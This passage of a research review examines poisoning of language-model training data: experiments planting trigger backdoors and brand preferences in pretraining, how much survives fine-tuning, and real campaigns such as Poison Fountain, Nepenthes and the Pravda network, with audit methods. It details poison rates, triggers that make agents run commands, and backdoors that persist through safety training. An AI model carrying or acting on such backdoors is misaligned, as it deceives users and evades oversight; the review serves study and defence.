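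Bordt and Pawelczyk later planted the gibberish and prompt-repeating backdoors in their own model, at a combined rate of about 0.11 per cent, and reproduced the results. Their training data contained poison throughout the run, so the experiment does not measure how long the backdoors would have lasted without continued poisoning.

All the models in the 2024 study trained on only about 5 per cent of the data for a full OLMo run, and they were noticeably weaker. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51 per cent on eight standard tests, compared with 63 per cent for the fully trained original. A full run at the same poison rate would contain twenty times as much poison, but a fixed set of poisoned documents would make up only one-twentieth as large a share of the data. The study shows that the effect of pretraining poison can survive post-training, but not how much of the effect of a fixed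 set of documents would survive after a full run.

### A preference that mostly fades

Graf and colleagues measured how much of an effect was lost in fine-tuning by testing the same models before and after it. They had planted a preference for one company over its rival in these models, then fine-tuned them on the chat and safety parts of Olmo 3's example answers, with no preference training. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model with 0.1 per cent poison, the preference had risen by 19.0 points, and only 2.6 points of that increase remained after fine-tuning.

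The table shows how many points of the rise remained after fine-tuning at each poison rate. The figures in brackets give this as a share of the original rise, calculated from the published scores.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 1.8 (60%) | 5.5 (58%) | 7.4 (40%) |
| 150 million | 3.1 (66%) | 5.3 (33%) | 5.6 (28%) |
| 260 million | 4.2 (65%) | 2.9 (19%) | 4.9 (25%) |
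| 709 million | 1.5 (14%) | 2.7 (15%) | 0.9 (4%) |
| 1.3 billion | 2.3 (21%) | 3.3 (18%) | 2.6 (14%) |

At the highest poison rate, the share that remained fell from about 40 per cent in the smallest model to under 15 per cent in the two largest. In the largest model, a hundred times as much poison made almost no difference to what remained, so a campaign that planted far more text would have gained little in the finished model.

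The smallest rises that remain after fine-tuning are hard to distinguish from chance. Fine-tuning changed the clean models' scores by 1 to 2 points, so a remaining rise of 0.9 points may not come from the poison. With poison in two other text formats, the rise left in the largest model was 2.2 points for one format and slightly below zero for the other.

Some of the apparent loss may also come from a change in the test format. The researchers tested each pretrained model in the same format as its poisoned texts, but tested the fine-tuned models in a chat format. If a model's preference depended partly on the original format, the model would score lower after fine-tuning even if it had forgotten nothing. Testing both the pretrained and fine-tuned models in several formats would separate forgetting from the effect of the format.

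### Do larger models keep more?

If larger models lose more of what they learned from poisoned text, today's commercial models may be safer than the small ones in these experiments. An influential earlier study, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), suggested the opposite. The researchers trained backdoors into models and then put the models through safety training. According to Souly and colleagues, the larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors. Later studies have had mixed results.

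| Study | What the model learned | Stage | In larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Backdoors | After pretraining | More likely to persist |
| Zhang and colleagues | Repeating the prompt after a trigger | Pretraining | Stronger after post-training |
| Zhang and colleagues | The other three aims | Pretraining | No clear pattern |
| Graf and colleagues | A preference without a trigger | Pretraining | Smaller share remained |
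| Hu and colleagues | Running a command after a trigger | Pretraining | Stronger after post-training |

The stage at which the poison enters training does not explain the difference by itself. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned on a large amount of malicious data, so their poison came later in training and was more concentrated than a web campaign could expect. But Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining data, and their attack also worked better in larger models.

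The presence of a trigger is a more promising explanation. All three results in which larger models did worse involve a trigger, while Graf and colleagues planted a preference without one. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations may gradually change how a model answers questions about companies without changing its response to a secret phrase. Larger models usually learn more from each example, so the same fine-tuning could change their ordinary answers more. However, the claims that Zhang and colleagues planted also had no trigger, and they did not clearly fade in larger models. That study included the three company pairs that Graf and colleagues later used.

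The two studies tested model sizes that hardly overlap. Graf and colleagues tested models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, while Hu and colleagues tested models from 0.6 billion to 4 billion. In the Graf study, the share that remained dropped most sharply between 260 million and 709 million parameters, then rose slightly from 709 million to 1.3 billion at all three poison rates. Persistence may fall with size among very small models and rise again among larger ones, but a rise of a point or two in a single pair of models is too little to establish this.

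The post-training recipe probably matters, but a lack of preference training cannot explain why the effect weakened in Graf and colleagues' experiments. Hu and colleagues used fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and the last two stages removed very little of the effect. In the 4-billion-parameter agent, their more effective trigger worked on 92.0 per cent of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after DPO and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. For the other trigger, the figures were 13.1, 13.8 and 10.5 per cent. These rates look high partly because a prompt counts as a success if the trigger works at least once in 32 attempts. If all prompts were equally susceptible, a rate of 92.7 per cent would mean the trigger worked on about 8 per cent of individual attempts.

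These figures also don't show whether Hu and colleagues' larger models kept more of the backdoor or learned it better to begin with. A pretrained model has not yet learned the format in which an agent receives its instructions, so they saw few successes before fine-tuning, even where the backdoor was already present.

The studies also differ in how much training each model got relative to its size. Hu and colleagues trained their smallest model on about 170 tokens per parameter and their largest on only 25, while Graf and colleagues kept the ratio the same for every size. To isolate the effect of model size, researchers would have to plant both a backdoor and a claim in the same models, measure both before and after identical post-training, and cover the range from 65 million parameters to several billion.

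### Effects that reverse or disappear from view

Post-training can reverse an effect as well as weaken it. After Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models and applied DPO, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI systems chose the bad option less often than the model without added documents. They suggest that an unwanted behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has already learned it. The documents about good behaviour had a more lasting effect. When the models also had a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents chose the bad option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model without added documents.

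However, when the researchers inserted documents about bad behaviour only late in training, some of the models remained worse after post-training. Poisoned text may therefore be harder to counteract in midtraining than in ordinary pretraining.

An effect can also disappear from a model's answers but remain in its parameters. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoors into an 8-billion-parameter model. As a possible defence, they then planted a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger, hoping it would overwrite the first. This erased the original backdoor in about 56 per cent of cases. In the others, the original survived, weakened, or began to produce the second backdoor's action.

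The researchers then trained the model to ignore the second trigger, which also removed nearly all the remaining original backdoors. In one such case, the model answered normally, but its internal calculations still contained traces related to the original trigger. The researchers did not test whether later training could bring the backdoor back. These backdoors came from concentrated fine-tuning, so those from a web campaign might be easier to erase.

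Standard tests of ability would not reveal the backdoors that survive. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, poisoned and clean models scored about the same on general tests and on ordinary command-line tasks. To learn how long such effects last, a developer could deliberately plant a harmless backdoor, as Zhang and colleagues propose. The developer could plant several at different poison rates in a large run and measure what remains after each stage, including midtraining.

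## Has a real poisoning campaign been shown to reach a model?

In the experiments on backdoors and planted claims, researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. Some people publish misleading text on the open web hoping a model will learn from it, but nobody has publicly shown that such a campaign changed how a model behaves.

To show that a real poisoning campaign reached a model, a researcher would need evidence that a crawler stored the text, that the text was in the data for a particular training run, and that it changed the finished model. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the next. Most stored pages never reach a training set, and a model that repeats a claim may have learned it from another source or found it through a web search while answering.

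### Poison Fountain and Nepenthes

Poison Fountain, which became public in January 2026, is a web service that generates faulty text and code for AI crawlers to collect. Its creators say on its website that machine intelligence is a threat to the human species and that they intend to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, repeats a claim from *The Register*, based on one anonymous source, that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

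Website owners take part by forwarding crawlers' requests to the service. The service's text is mostly imitation technical documentation, but one sample is a sports report about the Fort Worth Astros, a baseball team that doesn't exist.

Zhang and colleagues, who traced the output of both tools, describe a small operation. The service's developer started a Reddit forum for it in February 2026 and wrote more than half of the posts whose author is known. By June the developer had announced 11 new versions, each taking effect without any action by the participating sites. About 40 per cent of the forum's 306 threads contain a claim that the poison works, and 16 per cent contain doubts.

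A developer released Nepenthes in January 2025 as a trap that site owners install on their own servers to waste crawlers' time. Any effect on a model is a by-product. It builds sentences from common word sequences, so they sound right for only a few words at a time. For example, one page places "the Red Sox against the Dutch" outside the population of Las Vegas.

People who discuss these tools disagree about whether their output gets through training-data filters. Zhang and colleagues read 43 threads containing testable claims about this. In 11, people asserted that the output passes, and in 16 they expected filters to remove it. In four, people doubted that it reaches training data at all, and in one, someone claimed that it does. Measured survival ranges from zero to 94 per cent, depending on the tool and the pipeline, so each side is right about some of the output.

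### One page in FineWeb

Common Crawl has stored output from both tools. It has 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own feed, ten of code and four of text. At the survival rates measured for such text, about two of the four text documents would pass C4's pipeline, and probably one or none would pass FineWeb's. Sites that forward crawlers to the feed may have added more under their own addresses. All 14 captures date from 2026, too late for the version of FineWeb that Zhang and colleagues searched. Nobody has shown that Poison Fountain's output is in any training run's data.

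Output from Nepenthes got one step further, into FineWeb. The researchers searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two 2025 crawls and found one maze page. Its timestamp matches Common Crawl's record to the second, so both come from the same capture.

The crawl that the page came from held 34 maze pages, so at the pipeline's 3.0 per cent survival rate, about one would be expected to survive. Two other crawls from 2025, which the researchers did not search, held another 17 between them. If each page had the same chance of surviving, the chance that FineWeb contains at least one more is 1 − 0.97¹⁷, or about 40 per cent.

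Nobody has identified a training run that included this page, and a single page of scrambled sentences would be very unlikely to have a measurable effect if one did. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of these tools' output, so there is no evidence yet of what a larger amount would do. Poison Fountain's stated aim, general damage to a model, is also harder to achieve than a simple backdoor, because general damage seems to depend on the share of poison in the data, while a simple backdoor may need only a few hundred documents.

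### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected campaign is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin material in many languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of these sites in February 2024 and called them Portal Kombat. They published about 3.6 million articles that year. Most of these articles are copied or machine-translated from elsewhere. According to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, Katharina Bews, a journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, found that the German site had published over 800,000 articles in three years and took 80 per cent of its sources from Telegram channels.

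The idea that the network targets AI began as an inference. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, proposed the term "LLM grooming" for mass-producing false narratives to influence language models. In *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the group recalls that the sites were so hard for people to use that machines seemed to be the intended audience. A badly designed site could also have other purposes, such as impressing its funders.

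The evidence of intent is more direct for the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under US, UK and EU sanctions. Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg investigation, describes leaked plans for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. The plans included editing at least 100 items a month to influence search results and to "train" six AI platforms. They show that somebody in this business wanted to influence AI systems, but not that the attempt worked. The account does not connect these pages to the Pravda network.

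### What the chatbot audits measured

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims 33 per cent of the time. According to The Decoder's fuller breakdown, they repeated the claims in 33.5 per cent of answers, debunked them in 48.2 per cent and gave no clear answer in 18.2 per cent.

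Sadeghi and Blachez's audit could not distinguish what a chatbot had learned in training from what it had just looked up. They wrote of "retrieved data" and of flooding search results as well as web crawlers. The press often took the audit as proof about training anyway. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that the network's articles had entered the bots' training data.

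*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much lower rate. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each place. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Most of those 34 answers included a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed.

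The citations depended heavily on the question.

| Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Five from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| Five on details found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for an obscure invented event may find only the site that invented it. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing all its questions or its coding scheme, and failing to distinguish answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as false. The Decoder's breakdown does list answers that debunked a claim separately, but outsiders can't check how NewsGuard sorted them without the coding scheme.

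However, search results from the Pravda network don't explain most of the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, and it never cited a Pravda site. Across all four chatbots, only four answers used a Pravda link to support a claim. The rest may have come from other search results, from training, or from a tendency to answer "yes", since every question asked for a yes or a no. The researchers expected grooming to produce citations across many kinds of question. Looking for citations is a reasonable way to test whether the network has flooded search results, but it would miss claims that a model learned in training, because those don't come with a link.

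Newer audits report higher rates than that 5 per cent. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation outside the Pravda network. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, and another 31 per cent used them without naming their source. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70 per cent of 128 answers each.

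| Audit | Subject of the questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims that the Pravda network spread | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | A mix of obscure and widely debunked claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | about 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects chosen because they were data voids | about 70% |

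The audits in the last three rows used different models, questions and definitions, and GDI deliberately looked where reliable coverage was missing, so the results should not be read as a rapid rise. GDI's result is consistent with the data-void explanation and suggests that newer models are still vulnerable when a search returns little besides the campaign's material.

All of these audits tested chatbots that can search, so even a rate of 100 per cent would not show that training had changed anything. The same problem applies to two recent stunts presented as model poisoning. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on a personal website and found leading chatbots repeating it less than 24 hours later, which is far too soon for a crawl, a pretraining run and a release. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*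 (2026) cites an AI search summary on DuckDuckGo that contained the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies, but search summaries draw on current pages by design.

A correct answer from a chatbot that uses search also doesn't show that the underlying model is unaffected by poisoning. The chatbot may have found a good article that refutes the claim, when the same model without search would have repeated it.

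### Articles that a model could recite

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab looked for evidence that models had been trained on Pravda articles. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. This timing limits which models the articles could have reached. Olmo 3's web pages end in December 2024, so its pool can contain very few of them. FineWeb's later snapshots are more likely to include them, and someone could search for them there as Zhang and colleagues did for Nepenthes.

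DFRLab tested for memorisation in Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has had no post-training. The researchers gave it the opening of an article and checked whether it produced the rest. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so they could not test those.

The model did complete, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had captured the article at least 17 times that year. The model also reproduced most of a press release for a documentary by CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster. An exact continuation of a long and specific text is strong evidence that the model trained on that text or a copy of it.

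Of these cases, this one comes closest to meeting all three conditions. The texts were almost certainly in a run's data, and they changed the model enough for it to recite them. But RT and CGTN had reasons unrelated to AI for publishing them. The researchers also did not test whether the model would repeat the articles' claims in answer to an ordinary question, which is different from reciting an article after reading its first sentence.

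The same method found nothing from Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites in 2023. DFRLab correctly concludes that storage in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee that a model trains on a page. But the test can't show that Meta left these pages out, because a model usually can't reproduce a page that appeared in its training data only once or twice.

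| Case | In a stored crawl? | In a run's data? | Change in the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | Yes | Not shown | Not tested |
| Nepenthes | Yes | One page in FineWeb, no run identified | Not tested |
| Pravda network | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Doppelgänger site | Yes | Not shown | No recitation found |
| RT article | Yes | Almost certainly | Recitation, effect on answers not tested |

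This evidence does not establish DFRLab's claim that LLM training data "has already been compromised". DFRLab also cites the result that 250 documents are enough to compromise a model, but that experiment trained models to output gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. It is weak evidence of how many propaganda articles it would take to change a model's answers about Ukraine.

### How to test for an effect of training

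The most direct way to find a text in training data is to search the data, which works for open datasets. But a search for exact wording misses text that a service generates new for each request or that a developer has reworded, and a search by web address misses copies on other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes how Wikipedia contributors have cited Pravda sites, so the sites' content could reach training data through Wikipedia.

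To find out what a model has learned, a researcher can switch search off, or run an open model on a computer with no connection to the web. Any claim it then repeats comes from its parameters, but it may still be a guess. The researcher therefore needs control questions about equally plausible false claims that nobody has published:

effect = share of planted claims accepted − share of control claims accepted

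Suppose a model accepts 12 per cent of planted claims and 10 per cent of control claims. With 100 questions of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 percentage points, so the two-point gap could easily be chance. It would take about 5,000 questions of each kind to clearly distinguish that gap from chance.

How a question is asked also affects the answer. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) describes an audit of four open models, fine-tuned differently from the same base model, on ten contested wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The model adapted for Ukrainian was the least resistant to Russian disinformation when questioned in Russian, while the model adapted for Russian rejected it most strongly. The language and format of the question mattered more than which community a model was meant for, so a few answers in one language are a poor guide to what a model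 has learned.

A comparison of two models can help if one model's data ends before the campaign and the other's ends after it. The newer model will differ in many other ways, so the researcher should subtract the change in the control claims:

effect = (planted, after − planted, before) − (control, after − control, before)

If acceptance of planted claims rises from 8 to 14 per cent while that of the controls rises from 8 to 12, the estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, or two points. Even that difference may not be due to the campaign, because the Pravda sites mostly copy other outlets. A newer model could have learned the same claim from RT, a Telegram channel or a news report about the claim.

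Researchers can avoid this problem by planting harmless marker text of their own. They make up many similar strings, choose one at random, publish it and keep the others secret. Once a new model is out, they compare the probability it gives to each string. If N strings stayed secret and k of them score at least as well as the published one, the chance of a result this good without any training on the marker is

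p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

If none of 999 secret strings scores as well as the marker, p is 1 in 1,000. The test needs access to the model's probabilities, which closed products often don't provide. A negative result proves little, because a filter may remove an odd string that appears only once, or the model may forget it. A positive result shows only that a route from the web to the model is open. It can't show in hindsight whether the Pravda network used that route, and none of the studies of these campaigns used a marker.

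The strongest evidence that suspect pages changed a model's behavior would come from training the model twice, once with the pages and once without them. Researchers routinely do this with small models. For a large commercial model, it would mean paying for a second training run, and only the developer has the training data.

### What developers disclose

Developers of closed models disclose little that would help an outsider tell whether a given site was in the training data. In response to the Demos audit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT draws on a wide range of public sources and cites them, and that the company filters harmful content and works to detect covert influence campaigns, according to InternetUA. Meta publishes Llama's parameters but not its training data, so DFRLab had to infer what the data contained from what the model could recite. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose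 models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary can't show whether a particular page was included.

Some developers of open models say more. *TildeOpen LLM* describes removing domains under EU sanctions and the Pravda network from its Russian-language data, and filtering that data further by topic. Blocking domains excludes the network's own sites but not copies of its stories on other sites. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) had trained coders label 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist of propaganda domains missed most of the documents that supported Russian narratives, because mainstream sites also carried those narratives.

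A closed developer could search its training data for the Pravda network's addresses and publish the number of matches for each model without releasing the data. This would show for the first time whether any of the network's pages had been used to train a commercial model.
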